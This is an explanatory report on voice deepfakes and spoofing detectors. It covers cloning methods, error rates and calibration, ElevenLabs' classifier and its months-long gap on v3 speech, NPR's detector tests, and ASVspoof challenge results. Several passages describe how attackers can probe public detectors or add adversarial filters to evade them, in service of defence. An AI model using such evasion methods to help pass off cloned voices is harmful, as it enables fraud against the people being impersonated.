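# Do detectors released alongside generative voice models keep pace with spoofing attacks?

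## What is a voice spoofing attack, and how is a detector scored?

A voice spoofing attack presents synthetic, converted or replayed speech as the speech of a real person. Some attacks target a machine, typically a speaker verification system, which checks a claimed identity by comparing the voice with a sample the real customer enrolled. Others target a human listener. In 2019 a fraudster used an AI-generated voice to pose as the chief executive of a parent company and got its UK energy subsidiary to transfer $243,000. During the 2024 US primaries, robocalls to voters imitated President Joe Biden's voice. Both cases appear in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* by Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026).

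A detector is a classifier that scores whether speech is bona fide, meaning recorded from a real person, or spoofed. Some developers of voice generators release a detector for their own generator's speech and offer it as a safeguard. This paired detector starts with an advantage because the developer can train it on as much of the generator's output as they like. But an attacker can use a different generator. Most of the evidence on how paired detectors perform in that case is reported as error rates, which are easy to misread.

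### How a fake voice is made

The simplest attack is a replay attack, which needs no synthesis. Someone records the victim and plays the recording into the microphone. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) reviews an early experiment in which a verification system accepted 93% of replayed recordings.

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) describes text-to-speech (TTS) as a pipeline with a front end, an acoustic model and a waveform generator. The front end works out how to say the text, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine". The acoustic model turns the result into a compact description of the sound, which the waveform generator turns into audio. Some recent systems skip or shrink the front end and leave pronunciation to the model.

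Voice conversion (VC) takes a recording of one speaker and produces the same utterance in another speaker's voice. Most converters extract the linguistic content of the recording, remove as much of the source speaker's identity as they can, and resynthesise the content in the target voice. Resynthesis is essentially TTS, so VC and TTS now share most of their components.

Voice cloning means building a synthetic voice from a small sample of someone's speech. Older methods adapted or retrained the model for each new speaker. In the zero-shot method, which King calls the most prevalent in current research, the user prompts an unchanged model with a few seconds of the target's speech. A short clip from a public video can therefore be enough for an attempt.

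The last component of the pipeline matters most for detection. In many systems it is a neural vocoder, a network that converts a mel spectrogram (a chart of the energy in each frequency band over time, on a scale approximating human hearing) into a waveform. The newest systems tend to use a neural codec instead. Engineers first built these codecs to compress audio. An encoder turns sound into a sequence of discrete tokens, and a decoder rebuilds the sound from them. A generator such as VALL-E predicts the tokens one after another, much as a language model predicts words, and passes them to the codec's decoder. According to King, every waveform generator leaves tell-tale artefacts in its output, audible or not, and current detectors rely on them, probably too much.

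### Two targets, one detection problem

Research on detection began with attacks on automatic speaker verification systems. Early in the development of statistical speech synthesis, researchers noticed that synthetic speech fooled these systems very easily, even though it sounded poor by modern standards. King explains that the generator and the verifier used nearly the same statistical model of speech. Sahidullah and colleagues report an experiment with only 20 speakers in which a verification system accepted no human impostors but accepted more than 70% of synthetic attempts. A later experiment with about 300 speakers and two different verification systems found acceptance rates of 86% and 81%, so the small sample had not exaggerated the problem.

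To defend against spoofing, a separate detector called a countermeasure runs alongside the verification system and rejects spoofed speech. Since 2015, the ASVspoof challenges have given research teams common data and scoring for building countermeasures. The organisers distinguish physical access, where the attacker plays sound through the air into a microphone, from logical access, where the attacker feeds audio directly into the telephone line or app.

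Human listeners have needed protection from spoofing since synthetic speech became natural enough to deceive them. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online listening game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements on real clips and on fakes from 138 TTS and VC systems. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, slightly below the 72.9% in a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1% between the two games, so players in the newer one mistook real voices for fakes more than a third of the time. The players were volunteers and heard harder fakes more often, so 71.2% is a poor estimate of how often people identify an average fake. These factors less easily explain the fall in accuracy on real speech. A detector that ran alongside the game was right 94.5% of the time.

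The two lines of work have since merged. ASVspoof added a deepfake detection task in 2021, and the 2024 edition had a track for each target (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, *ASVspoof 5*, 2024). In one, the attacker clones a victim's voice and posts the recording on social media. In the other, the attacker injects the clone into a telephone line to get past a verification system. "Countermeasure" and "deepfake detector" now refer to much the same software, but the two uses differ in what happens after an alarm. A bank's system can refuse the voice and ask for a password, while a person warned during a call still has to decide what to do.

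### What is inside a detector

A detector consists of a feature extractor, which reduces the audio to informative numbers, and a classifier, which turns those numbers into a score.

The oldest extractors use hand-designed formulas. Constant Q cepstral coefficients, devised shortly after the first ASVspoof challenge, summarise the spectrum of each short slice of sound, with finer frequency resolution in the low range. They remain useful a decade later. King suspects this is because their designers had real speech in mind and did not fit them to any particular kind of fake.

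Other detectors take the raw waveform as input and learn their own features. RawNet2, one of two baseline systems in ASVspoof 5, passes four seconds of audio (64,000 samples) through a fixed bank of 20 filters, a stack of learned layers, and finally a recurrent layer that condenses the clip into one representation. AASIST, the other baseline, keeps a RawNet2-style encoder and adds graph attention, which relates patterns across frequency bands to patterns across time. Both performed strongly on earlier ASVspoof data.

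Self-supervised features come from a large model, such as wav2vec 2.0, trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech to predict stretches hidden from it. A detector's developer feeds the model's internal representations into a classifier, often AASIST, and may also fine-tune the large model on examples of fakes. Most of the well-performing entries in the part of ASVspoof 5 that allowed outside data worked this way, often with several systems combined. King warns that fine-tuning may raise accuracy on the kinds of fake in the training data but lower it on unseen synthesis methods, meaning generators whose output was not in that data.

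### From a score to an error rate

A detector gives each clip a single score, and by the usual convention a higher score means the clip is more likely to be bona fide. Clips that score above a chosen threshold pass, and those below it raise an alarm. Raising the threshold stops more fakes but also rejects more real people. As long as the scores of real and fake clips overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors.

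The names of the two errors are confusing because the ASVspoof papers take their terms from speaker verification, where the goal is to detect the genuine speaker. Rejecting a genuine speaker is therefore a "miss" and accepting a fake is a "false alarm", the reverse of what most readers would expect from a detector of fakes.

| What the detector does | Plain name | ASVspoof papers | Speaker verification |
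|---|---|---|---|
| Labels bona fide speech as spoofed | False positive | Miss | False rejection |
| Labels spoofed speech as bona fide | Missed fake | False alarm | False acceptance |

Not every paper on audio deepfakes follows ASVspoof's terminology. For example, *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a "false-positive rate" of 11.25%, which is the share of real recordings that its system labeled fake.

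The most common measure of a detector's performance is its equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of bona fide clips flagged as fake equals the share of spoofed clips missed. Guessing gives an EER of 50%. The EER is convenient because the evaluator doesn't have to decide which error is worse. Its weakness is that the evaluator picks the threshold after the test, using the correct labels, while a bank has to set its threshold before the calls come in.

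For that reason ASVspoof 5 replaced the EER as its main measure with a detection cost function, which weighs the two errors by how often they can occur and how much harm they do. The organisers assumed that 5% of clips are spoofed and that a missed fake costs ten times as much as a false positive. Bona fide clips are then 19 times as common as fakes, while an error on one of them costs a tenth as much, and 19 divided by 10 gives the weight in the formula:

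**cost(t) = 1.9 × P_miss(t) + P_fa(t)**

Here *t* is the threshold, P_miss is the share of bona fide clips that the detector rejects, and P_fa is the share of fakes that it accepts. A system that accepts every clip has a P_miss of 0 and a P_fa of 1, which gives a cost of exactly 1, so a detector with that cost is no more useful than having none.

The organisers computed this cost twice for each entry, once at the best possible threshold, again chosen with hindsight, and once at a threshold fixed in advance from the assumed costs and proportions. The gap between the two results measures calibration, meaning whether a detector's scores can serve as evidence without retuning. *QBFF* (2026) explains that about 90% of the recordings a calibrated detector rates as 90% likely to be bona fide should be bona fide.

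Calibration can fail completely in a detector that ranks clips very well. The winner of the ASVspoof 5 track that allowed outside data had an EER of 2.59% and a detection cost of 0.075 at the best threshold, but a cost of 1.0 at the preset threshold. Wang and colleagues explain that the system mapped its scores to between 0 and 1, above the preset threshold of about −0.64, so every fake passed. The third-placed entry had a slightly worse EER, 3.42%, but its cost at the preset threshold was 0.1375, which made it the better of the two to install as delivered.

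Rescaling the scores is easy, and the organisers encouraged calibrated scores but didn't require them, so the winner's failure is weak evidence about how well it distinguishes real speech from fake. But rescaling requires example data. In *WeDefense* (2026), a toolkit for fake-audio detection, calibrating one self-supervised detector on the ASVspoof 5 development set cut its preset-threshold cost on the evaluation set from 0.417 to 0.224. The same paper warns that calibration often fails when the test data differ from the training data. Speech from a new generator differs in this way.

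### Why most alarms can be wrong

A person who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. The EER doesn't measure this, because the likelihood also depends on what share of the recordings are fake.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 calls, 100 of them from cloned voices, and its detector misses 1% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. It catches 99 clones but also flags 9,999 genuine calls, so about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are correct. If both error rates are 5%, it catches 95 clones and flags 49,995 genuine calls, so about one alarm in 527 is correct.

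Neither error rate is pessimistic. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper on a commercial detector, cites a public leaderboard on which the best commercial systems have EERs between 0.38% and 0.79% on ASVspoof 5 data. The detector in Müller and Choong's listening game was wrong about 5.5% of clips. For half of the bank's alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about one genuine call in 10,000. The bank can move the threshold to raise fewer alarms, but it will then miss more clones, and it can't work out how many more from the EER.

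Whether such a detector is still worth having depends on what each kind of error costs. At the ASVspoof 5 ratio, a missed clone costs ten times as much as a false positive, and the 1% detector would cost the bank more than it saves. Its 9,999 false positives and one missed clone would cost 10,009 units, while letting all 100 clones through without a detector would cost 1,000. The detector becomes worthwhile only if a missed clone costs more than 101 times as much as a false positive. That is plausible if an alarm only triggers one more security question and a successful fraud empties an account, but much less plausible if an alarm blocks the caller.

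The figure of 100 clones in a million calls is an assumption, and real proportions vary enormously. For video, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggested that fakes may be rarer than one in a million. At that rate, even an extremely accurate detector would raise more false alarms than correct ones. The proportion is higher among recordings that somebody already has reason to doubt. If 100 out of 1,000 suspicious calls are clones, the 1% detector raises 99 correct alarms and 9 wrong ones, so 92% of its alarms are right. The same software can therefore be nearly useless for screening all calls but quite informative in an investigation. For this reason, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, want evaluators to state the proportion of attacks they assume whenever they report how many interventions were justified. Benchmarks do not supply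 a realistic proportion, since about four out of five clips in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set for stand-alone detectors are fakes.

Detection tries to infer from the sound alone whether a voice is real. Three other defences use different evidence. A watermark is an inaudible signal that a cooperating generator adds to its audio so that a matching decoder can recognise it. Signed provenance is a cryptographically signed record, attached to a file, of the file's origin and edits. Caller authentication establishes who is on a call without relying on the voice, for example through the callbacks and shared-knowledge checks that Ho and colleagues discuss.

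## Which voice generators came with a detector, and how well has it worked?

In 2019, researchers argued for pairing text generators with detectors. Several voice developers later released detectors of their own.

### The case for pairing began with text

Grover is a language model that writes fake news articles, and its developers built it to study defences against them. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) reports that people rated propaganda as more trustworthy after Grover rewrote it, and that Grover was good at recognising machine-written news, even when a much larger model had written it. The developers argued for releasing generators like Grover because real adversaries could already train one, so secrecy would mostly deprive defenders of a detector.

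OpenAI took a similar step with GPT-2, a general text generator whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. Its researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text, to distinguish GPT-2's writing from human writing. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that the detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2, and that it needed roughly 70 English words to exceed 90% accuracy.

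RoBERTa beat detectors of the same size that OpenAI had built from GPT-2, even though it shares neither GPT-2's architecture nor its tokenizer (the component that splits text into units). This casts doubt on the idea that a generator is the best detector of its own output. A developer's main advantage seems to be early and unlimited access to examples, and outsiders gain much of that advantage once they can use the generator too.

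The OpenAI researchers also found that detectors trained on the output of larger GPT-2 models did well on smaller ones, but detectors trained on smaller models did worse on larger ones. A developer who improves the generator without updating the detector should therefore expect the detector to become less accurate. ElevenLabs, a voice company, had a similar problem in 2025.

### From a practice to a proposed rule

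In 2023 a group of researchers proposed making a detector compulsory. The first version was the Global Partnership on AI's *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, published in July, and Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues published a revised version in October as *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*. Under their rule, an organisation could not release a general-purpose generative model to the public until it had demonstrated a reliable detector for the model's output. After release, the detector would have to be free for anyone to use.

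Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People need to know whether a person or a machine produced something, because they judge the two differently. A teacher marking an essay wants to know how much the student has learned, and a moderator wants to know whether a post belongs to an automated campaign.
2. Labels can't fully meet this need, because the people who pass content on may leave the label off. The public therefore needs a tool that can check any item, wherever it turns up.
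3. Detectors that examine only the content will get worse as generators improve, because a better imitation leaves fewer differences to find.
4. A reliable detector therefore needs help from the generator. The generator might add a watermark, or the developer might keep a private log of all output and let the detector search it for a match.
5. Only the developer can build in that help, so the developer should be responsible for providing a working detector.

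The claim that better generators leave less to detect is weaker for speech than for text. Most of the detail in an audio file has no effect on what a listener hears, so a generator can fool people and still leave traces that software can find. In Müller and Choong's listening game, for example, the detector did far better than the players. For speech, the bigger problem may be that each new generator leaves different traces. If so, detectors would still need the developer's help, but the developer could also help by providing new training examples.

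Knott and colleagues list methods that exploit statistical features of a generator's output as an option, but their argument offers little support for training a classifier once and leaving it unchanged. They want each new generator to come with a detector that works "in the current adversarial context", meaning against the evasion methods in use at the time. They also want evaluators to test the detector on real and generated examples that were not in its training data. They leave it to whoever interprets the law to set acceptable error rates.

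A person with a suspicious clip usually doesn't know which generator to suspect. Knott and colleagues therefore propose a single tool that queries the detectors for all the commonly used generators and combines the answers. They expect a few generators to dominate the market, which would keep the number of detectors manageable. But false positives accumulate as detectors are added. If the tool consulted 20 detectors, each wrongly flagged 1% of real recordings, and their mistakes were independent, about 18% of real recordings would trigger at least one alarm. To prevent this, each detector would need a much stricter threshold than it would use alone, and would therefore miss more fakes.

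The rule also depends on compliance. Knott and colleagues accept that state-sponsored attackers would ignore it and that open-source models would be harder to police. They point out that most open models are modifications of a few well-known ones, so licence terms on those could extend the obligation to many others. That would help with ordinary users, but a fraudster has no reason to respect the licence.

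### What voice developers released

James Betker published Tortoise, an open-source text-to-speech system, in 2022 with a classifier that estimates how likely a clip is to have come from Tortoise. In the project's notes, Betker reported 100% accuracy on the sample clips in the project's own folders, which is a much easier test than the one Knott and colleagues ask for. Betker also advised users to treat a positive result as a strong signal rather than proof, because people can fool classifiers and false positives can occur.

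In 2023, Suno released a simple classifier for the output of its open-source generator, Bark, and described the classifier's accuracy as high. Like Betker's, this classifier targets one generator. Anyone can download an open model and retrain it on new voices or replace its waveform generator, but doing so does not update the classifier in the original repository.

Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023 and reported a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's speech from real recordings, but it withheld the generator because of the risk of misuse. The classifier showed that detection was possible at the time. It provides little evidence about whether detectors keep pace with attacks, because attackers outside Meta couldn't use Voicebox.

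Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning, also still sells Resemble Detect, a detector for synthetic speech in general. According to Telnyx's *Deepfake Detection* page, customers of Telnyx's phone platform can turn the detector on for live calls. Telnyx, which sells this service, says the detector inspects the audio frame by frame and returns a verdict in under four seconds, early enough for a company to interrupt the call or pass it to an employee. A buyer would also need to know how often the detector misses synthetic speech and how often it flags real speech in telephone audio.

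Other companies sold voice cloning before they had any detector. PlayHT's service was already producing clones in 2024 when the company told NPR, the US public radio network, that its tool for detecting AI voices was still in development (*Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio*).

### ElevenLabs and the v3 gap

The best-documented case is the AI Speech Classifier from ElevenLabs, one of the largest voice-generation companies. ElevenLabs launched it in 2023 as a free web page where anyone could upload a clip and check whether it contained audio generated by ElevenLabs. The company claimed over 99% accuracy on unmodified clips and over 90% on clips with added reverb or codec compression. It warned that further processing would lower accuracy and that extra audio tracks would affect the result.

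These conditions exclude much real use. A telephone call compresses the voice whether or not the attacker intends it, and a clip on social media may have been compressed several times and had music added. The 99% figure applies to a file straight from the generator, which is the version a victim or journalist is least likely to have.

At launch, ElevenLabs said that its classifier covered only its own speech and that much audio from other commercial and open-source models remained undetected. According to NPR, the company's website later said the tool could also detect other providers' audio, but independent research found that it did so poorly. The company had dropped that claim by the time of NPR's report in 2024.

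ElevenLabs now reports different figures in its documentation page *Audio detector*. On the company's own unmodified files, the classifier has 99% precision (the share of positive results that are correct) and 80% recall (the share of ElevenLabs clips it catches). It therefore misses one in five ElevenLabs clips even when nobody has altered them.

It is hard to say how much performance has changed since launch without knowing the mix of test clips behind the figures. If half the clips came from ElevenLabs, precision of 99% and recall of 80% would mean an overall accuracy of about 90%, whereas accuracy above 99% would require recall above 98%. The classifier may have become worse at recognising the company's speech as newer models were added, or the launch figure may have measured something else.

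As in the example of the bank's calls, precision also depends on how common ElevenLabs speech is among the clips. In the same half-and-half test, the classifier would wrongly flag about 0.8% of the other clips. At that false positive rate, precision would fall from 99% to about 9% if only one clip in 1,000 came from ElevenLabs. That case is closer to a platform screening every upload than to a journalist checking one suspicious clip.

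The larger problem came with v3, ElevenLabs' most expressive generator. The company announced a public alpha on 5 June 2025, according to Blockchain News. In *Introducing Eleven v3 (alpha)*, ElevenLabs says it built the model "from the ground up" to produce sighs, whispers, laughter and natural interruptions. On a 2025 version of its *AI Speech Classifier* page, the company warned that this public detector did not reliably classify v3 audio.

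ElevenLabs widened access to v3 while the company had no other public means of recognising the model's speech. Its *Changelog* (2025) records that customers could build v3 into their own software from 20 August 2025, and Blockchain News' *Eleven v3 Latest Release* dates general availability to 2 February 2026. The model also changed between the alpha and the general release, and users preferred the finished version 72% of the time in a comparison reported by Reeve in *Eleven v3 is Now Generally Available*. A classifier retrained on the alpha's speech might therefore have needed retraining again eight months later.

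ElevenLabs eventually adopted SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermarking system, which doesn't depend on recognising how a particular model sounds. Sood (2026) reported the change on 26 June 2026 in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*. The company began with text-to-speech from free users and launched a new Audio Detector to read the watermark (Fletcher, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*). It planned to extend the watermark to all subscription tiers and audio products during July (ElevenLabs, *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*). The next model, v4, arrived on 28 September 2026, and *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) describes its architecture as entirely new.

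| Date | Event | Public check for the newest ElevenLabs speech |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ElevenLabs launches the AI Speech Classifier | Classifier |
| 5 June 2025 | v3 alpha opens to the public | Classifier, unreliable on v3 |
| 20 August 2025 | Customers can build v3 into their own software | No watermark yet |
| 2 February 2026 | v3 becomes generally available | No watermark yet |
| Late June 2026 | Watermarking begins | Watermark on free users' TTS and some paid features |
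| July 2026 | Planned extension to all tiers and products | Watermark on everything, if the company kept to its schedule |
| 28 September 2026 | v4 launches | Watermark, on the same condition |

The gap for new v3 speech from free users therefore lasted more than a year, from early June 2025 to late June 2026, and up to about a month longer for many paying users. ElevenLabs states that no audio from before June 2026 carries the watermark, so v3 clips saved from that year are unmarked, and the gap may be permanent for them.

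ElevenLabs does not appear to have closed the gap by retraining the classifier. In a help article comparing the two tools, the company calls the classifier a "legacy tool" that works only with its older TTS models. The article does not list those models, but it describes watermarking as new, which suggests that ElevenLabs wrote it around the middle of 2026, when v3 was its latest model.

Visitors to the classifier's page could easily miss this limitation. In November 2026 ElevenLabs was still inviting people to upload a sample and see the probability that it came from its technology. The warning about v3 no longer appeared beside the upload box or in the page's main text. The company may have improved the classifier before removing the warning, but that would be hard to reconcile with the help article.

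The newer Audio Detector looks for a watermark first and runs the classifier if it finds none. According to ElevenLabs, a positive result from either method counts as a positive. This gives the widest coverage, but the classifier's false positives carry over. A negative result is still ambiguous because the clip could be a real recording, or it could come from another company's generator, from v3 before the watermark, or from an older model after heavy editing. It could also come from ElevenLabs' own website, because the company generally doesn't watermark speech from the third-party models it offers there.

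ElevenLabs has continued to promote the classifier for serious uses. In *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), the company says it will train members of Comprova, a coalition of 42 Brazilian media organisations, to use the classifier and other detection tools for verification. It published this in July and updated it in October, the month of Brazil's elections. A positive result from the classifier is useful to fact-checkers, but they can learn very little from a negative result for a clip that sounds like v3. The training would need to make that clear.

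The company also seems to be moving beyond detecting its own speech. Sacra's *ElevenLabs*, an investment research profile, mentions a newer product that analyses live audio to assess whether a caller is a person or an AI, and its intended customers include government agencies. Such a product is harder to build than the original classifier because it has to work on generators that ElevenLabs does not control. But it would address attacks that use somebody else's generator, which a paired detector can't do.

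### What outside tests found

In an early public test of audio detection, Pindrop Security, a voice-fraud detection company, analysed the Biden robocall of January 2024 and concluded that its maker had used ElevenLabs' technology (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024). ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. An outside company could therefore trace a fake to a particular generator, which fits OpenAI's finding that a detector need not share the generator's design.

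Most tools did worse on the same recording. Tuquero (2024), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, ran it through four tools that claimed to detect AI-generated audio, and only one flagged it as probably fake. That is a poor result for a recording that had been in the national news for two months, but one clip isn't enough to rank the tools.

NPR ran a larger test in 2024. Its reporters used PlayHT to clone the voices of three colleagues, supplying four 30-second samples for each voice. They then sent 84 clips, each five to eight seconds long, to three detection companies. About half were excerpts from real radio stories, and the rest were clones saying the same words, so no detector could do well by picking up on differences in the script.

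NPR tested three detectors on 84 clips and reports that Pindrop's tool got all but three right. A tool called AI or Not got about half wrong, which is no better than guessing, and missed most of the clones. AI Voice Detector got 20 wrong when the reporters applied the company's own threshold of 60%. With so few clips, even Pindrop's true error rate could be from about 1% to 10%. All the clips came from three speakers and one generator, so the detectors' error rates on other voices are even less certain.

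After speaking to NPR, AI Voice Detector changed its thresholds so that any score between 20% and 80% counted as inconclusive. Its errors fell from 20 to five because it gave no verdict on 32 of the 84 clips. An inconclusive result is better than a false one, especially for a journalist, but the detector was still wrong on about one in ten of the 52 clips that did get a verdict.

AI or Not released an updated model after NPR told the company which generator the reporters had used. The new model caught most of the clones but mistook more real voices for fakes, and it returned error messages for some clips. This supports one part of the case for releasing detectors alongside generators, since knowing the generator helped the company detect the clones. A test that used only fakes would have missed the increase in false alarms.

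None of these three tools was a paired detector, and all of them may have changed since 2024. NPR's test is best read as a record of what a buyer could get that year. It did not directly measure how well ElevenLabs' classifier recognises ElevenLabs' speech. The main evidence on that is still the company's own figures and its warning about v3.

### Should attackers be able to use the detector too?

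A free public detector lets a journalist or a worried relative check a clip without asking the developer's permission, but it also lets an attacker test a fake before using it. The attacker can upload the clip, add compression or reverb, upload it again, and keep the version the detector scores as most likely to be real. This is easier when the detector returns a precise probability rather than only a verdict, because the attacker can see small improvements. ElevenLabs' classifier returns a probability and requires no login.

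If a developer goes further and publishes the detector's code and trained weights, an attacker can run it as often as they like without the developer seeing the attempts. They can also calculate which small changes to the audio will lower the score fastest, instead of finding them by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledged in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that adversaries with access to its GPT-2 detector could evade detection more easily, but it released the code to help research on detection. The developers of Tortoise and Bark likewise published their voice detectors.

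When a voice generator is public, keeping its detector private offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can generate thousands of clips, train a substitute detector on them and practise evading it. Changes that fool the substitute may not fool the original, so secrecy still makes the attack slower and less certain. This matters most against a skilled and patient attacker, such as someone trying to get past a bank's verification system.

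Many attackers put in little effort. According to Tuquero, the street magician who made the Biden robocall needed 20 minutes and $1. Someone like that may never think of testing the clip against a detector, in which case defenders lose almost nothing by making the detector public. A public detector also helps the people who have to respond, such as local reporters and election officials, who usually can't buy a commercial service.

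Some evidence favours restricted tools. Pindrop, which made the fewest errors in NPR's test, sells only to businesses. AI or Not's chief executive told NPR that the company trains its models for each client's use, so its general public model is less accurate. Neither point shows that secrecy itself improves detection, because a business customer can tell the developer whether the audio comes from phone calls or online videos, and detection is easier when a tool is fitted to one kind of recording.

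Some companies' arrangements fall between keeping a detector private and opening it to everyone. According to the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, Google first introduced the detector for its SynthID watermark internally, opened it to journalists and early testers in 2025, and made it widely available in its own products between late 2025 and 2026. ElevenLabs requires users of its Audio Detector to sign in with a free account. A login won't stop a determined attacker, but it lets the company notice someone uploading 50 slightly different versions of the same clip. Returning a verdict instead of a percentage would give an attacker less information from each attempt, but it would also give honest users less information about how strong the evidence is.

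Restricting access to a detector also keeps outsiders from checking how well it works. NPR could test AI or Not because the company accepted its clips, and it found that the detector missed most of the clones. ElevenLabs' users could learn about the v3 gap because the company posted a warning on the classifier's public page. A developer that restricts its detector could at least let independent researchers test it on every new model and publish both error rates.

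## How have detectors done on unseen synthesis methods in the ASVspoof challenges?

Most of the evidence on paired detectors comes from the companies that offer them. The ASVspoof challenges are better evidence of how detectors cope with unfamiliar generators, because the organisers keep some spoofing methods out of the training data. Every team gets the same labelled training set and a development set for tuning. The teams then score each clip in an unlabelled evaluation set, and the organisers calculate the error rates. The entries are general detectors, but the test resembles what happens when an attacker avoids a paired detector by using somebody else's generator.

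### From 2015 to 2021

The first challenge, in 2015, used ten TTS and VC methods and high-quality recordings of 106 speakers. Five "known" methods appeared in every part of the data, and five "unknown" methods appeared only in the evaluation set. The winning team had an average EER of 0.41% on the known methods and 2.01% on the unknown ones. The fourth-placed team had an EER of 0.003% on the known methods but averaged 5.23% on the unknown ones. Among the top five teams, the winner had the highest error on known methods, so a near-perfect score on those methods did not predict performance on unknown ones.

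One attack, S10, caused most of the errors. It used MaryTTS, an open-source system that joins snippets of recorded speech, a technique called unit selection. Averages across the five unknown methods understate how poorly a detector could do on S10. The fourth-placed team averaged 5.23%, which would mean an EER of about 26% on S10 if it made no errors on the other four. By the same arithmetic, the winner's EER on S10 was at most about 10%.

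The 2017 challenge covered only replayed recordings, so it did not test detectors on unseen synthesis methods.

By 2019 neural generators such as WaveNet and Tacotron 2 had arrived, and listeners could not tell some of the fakes in the ASVspoof 2019 database from real speech. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes a logical access training set with six spoofing methods, four text-to-speech and two voice conversion. The evaluation set had 13 methods, two known and 11 new. Some of the new methods used techniques similar to the known ones, but none used the same complete algorithm.

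Error rates on this evaluation set vary a lot by type of attack. Singh, Mahapatra and colleagues trained three detectors on the 2019 data in *Not All Attacks Are Learned Equally in Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026). RawNet2 had an equal error rate of 4.60% overall, but 0.98% on text-to-speech and 10.24% on voice conversion. The gap was smaller for AASIST (0.64% and 1.70%) and almost disappeared for a detector with self-supervised features (0.55% and 0.75%).

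The same researchers then retrained the detectors after removing each possible pair of the four TTS methods from the training set. The self-supervised detector's overall EER stayed between 0.52% and 1.52% for five of the six pairs, but rose to 17.81% when A1 and A4 were both removed. Keeping either one was enough to prevent this rise. AASIST depended more heavily on A4. Its EER was between 2.12% and 3.22% in the three runs that kept A4, and between 8.74% and 18.36% in the three that dropped it.

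Part of this damage may occur because removing a training method can turn one of the two known evaluation methods into an unknown one. But the amount of training data was not the main problem. When Singh and colleagues kept all six methods and halved the number of TTS clips, the self-supervised detector's EER rose only from 0.56% to 0.70%. This is a problem for developers of paired detectors, who can produce unlimited clips from one generator but may lack the one other kind of fake that would make the detector work more widely.

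The 2021 edition had no training set of its own, so teams had to rely on the 2019 training data, according to *Spooftral* (2026), a paper on using an audio language model as a detector. The organisers passed the logical access clips through telephone codecs and the clips in a new deepfake track through media codecs such as MP3. This was overdue, since *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) acknowledges that earlier challenge recordings were fairly free of noise and compression.

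The logical access track reused the 13 attacks from 2019 and sent them through seven codec and channel conditions, so it mostly tested whether a detector still works over a phone line. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) describes these conditions. The deepfake track also used new sources of speech, including the 2020 Voice Conversion Challenge, a separate competition for building voice converters. One team came first in both tracks, with an EER of 1.32% in logical access and 15.64% in the deepfake track. Compression alone is unlikely to explain the higher error, because the same team coped well with telephone codecs. The new converters and the new recordings are more plausible causes, but the track introduced both at once, so the overall result doesn't show how much each contributed.

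### How ASVspoof 5 let attackers practise

Earlier editions used about 100 speakers in studio conditions. For ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, the organisers took audiobook recordings from almost 2,000 people, who had all used their own rooms and equipment. They also gave the attackers a chance to practise, which Wang and colleagues describe in three steps:

1. One group of contributors built TTS systems from a first portion of the speech. The organisers used the output to train stand-in detectors and a stand-in speaker verification system.
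2. A second group built TTS and VC systems from another portion, tried their cloned voices on the stand-ins, and tuned their generators according to the results.
3. The second group then used the tuned generators to clone the speakers in a third portion. These clones became the fakes in the development and evaluation sets.

The stand-in detectors included AASIST and RawNet2, the same designs as the two challenge baselines. The baselines had done well on earlier data but did badly here, with EERs of 29.12% and 36.04%. This was partly because the generators were unfamiliar and the recordings noisier, but many of the fakes also came from people who had tested their attacks on similar detectors. Someone who tests clips against a free public detector before using them is doing something similar.

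The training set contained eight attacks, all of them TTS. Four were variants of two others, so a team that trained only on this set saw four distinct systems and no voice conversion. The development set had eight more attacks and the evaluation set another 16. Seven of the 16 added an adversarial filter to the fake speech, such as Malafide, designed to mislead detectors, or Malacopula, designed to mislead speaker verification. The organisers also compressed much of the evaluation set, using telephone codecs, MP3, the neural codec Encodec and others.

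Many of the 16 evaluation attacks were closely related to attacks in the development set, although all 16 were officially unseen. A21 is the development attack A09 with a different vocoder, A23 is A09 with the Malafide filter, and A26 is the development attack A16 with background noise from the genuine recordings. According to the organisers' list, seven of the 16 build on a development attack in this way. An eighth, A28, uses the same open-source cloning system, YourTTS, as the development attack A14. The overlap helped teams less than it might have, because the stricter version of the challenge allowed them to use the development set only for validation, not training.

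### What outside data and pretrained models changed

The stricter closed condition limited teams to the challenge's own data. 27 teams beat the better baseline, and the best entry had an EER of 8.61%. In the open condition, teams could add outside data and pretrained models as long as these did not overlap with the evaluation data, and the best EER was 2.59%.

Stronger teams choosing the open condition can't explain the difference, because several teams entered both. Their results, from Wang and colleagues, are as follows:

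| Team | Closed condition, EER | Open condition, EER | Pretrained self-supervised model in the open entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | 14.33% | 2.59% | Yes |
| T27 | 26.17% | 3.42% | Yes |
| T23 | 20.13% | 4.16% | Yes |
| T13 | 14.75% | 4.50% | Yes |
| T06 | 28.41% | 5.02% | Yes |
| T47 | 9.18% | 9.18% | No |

T47 was the second-best team in the closed condition. It apparently entered much the same system in the open one, where it came 26th.

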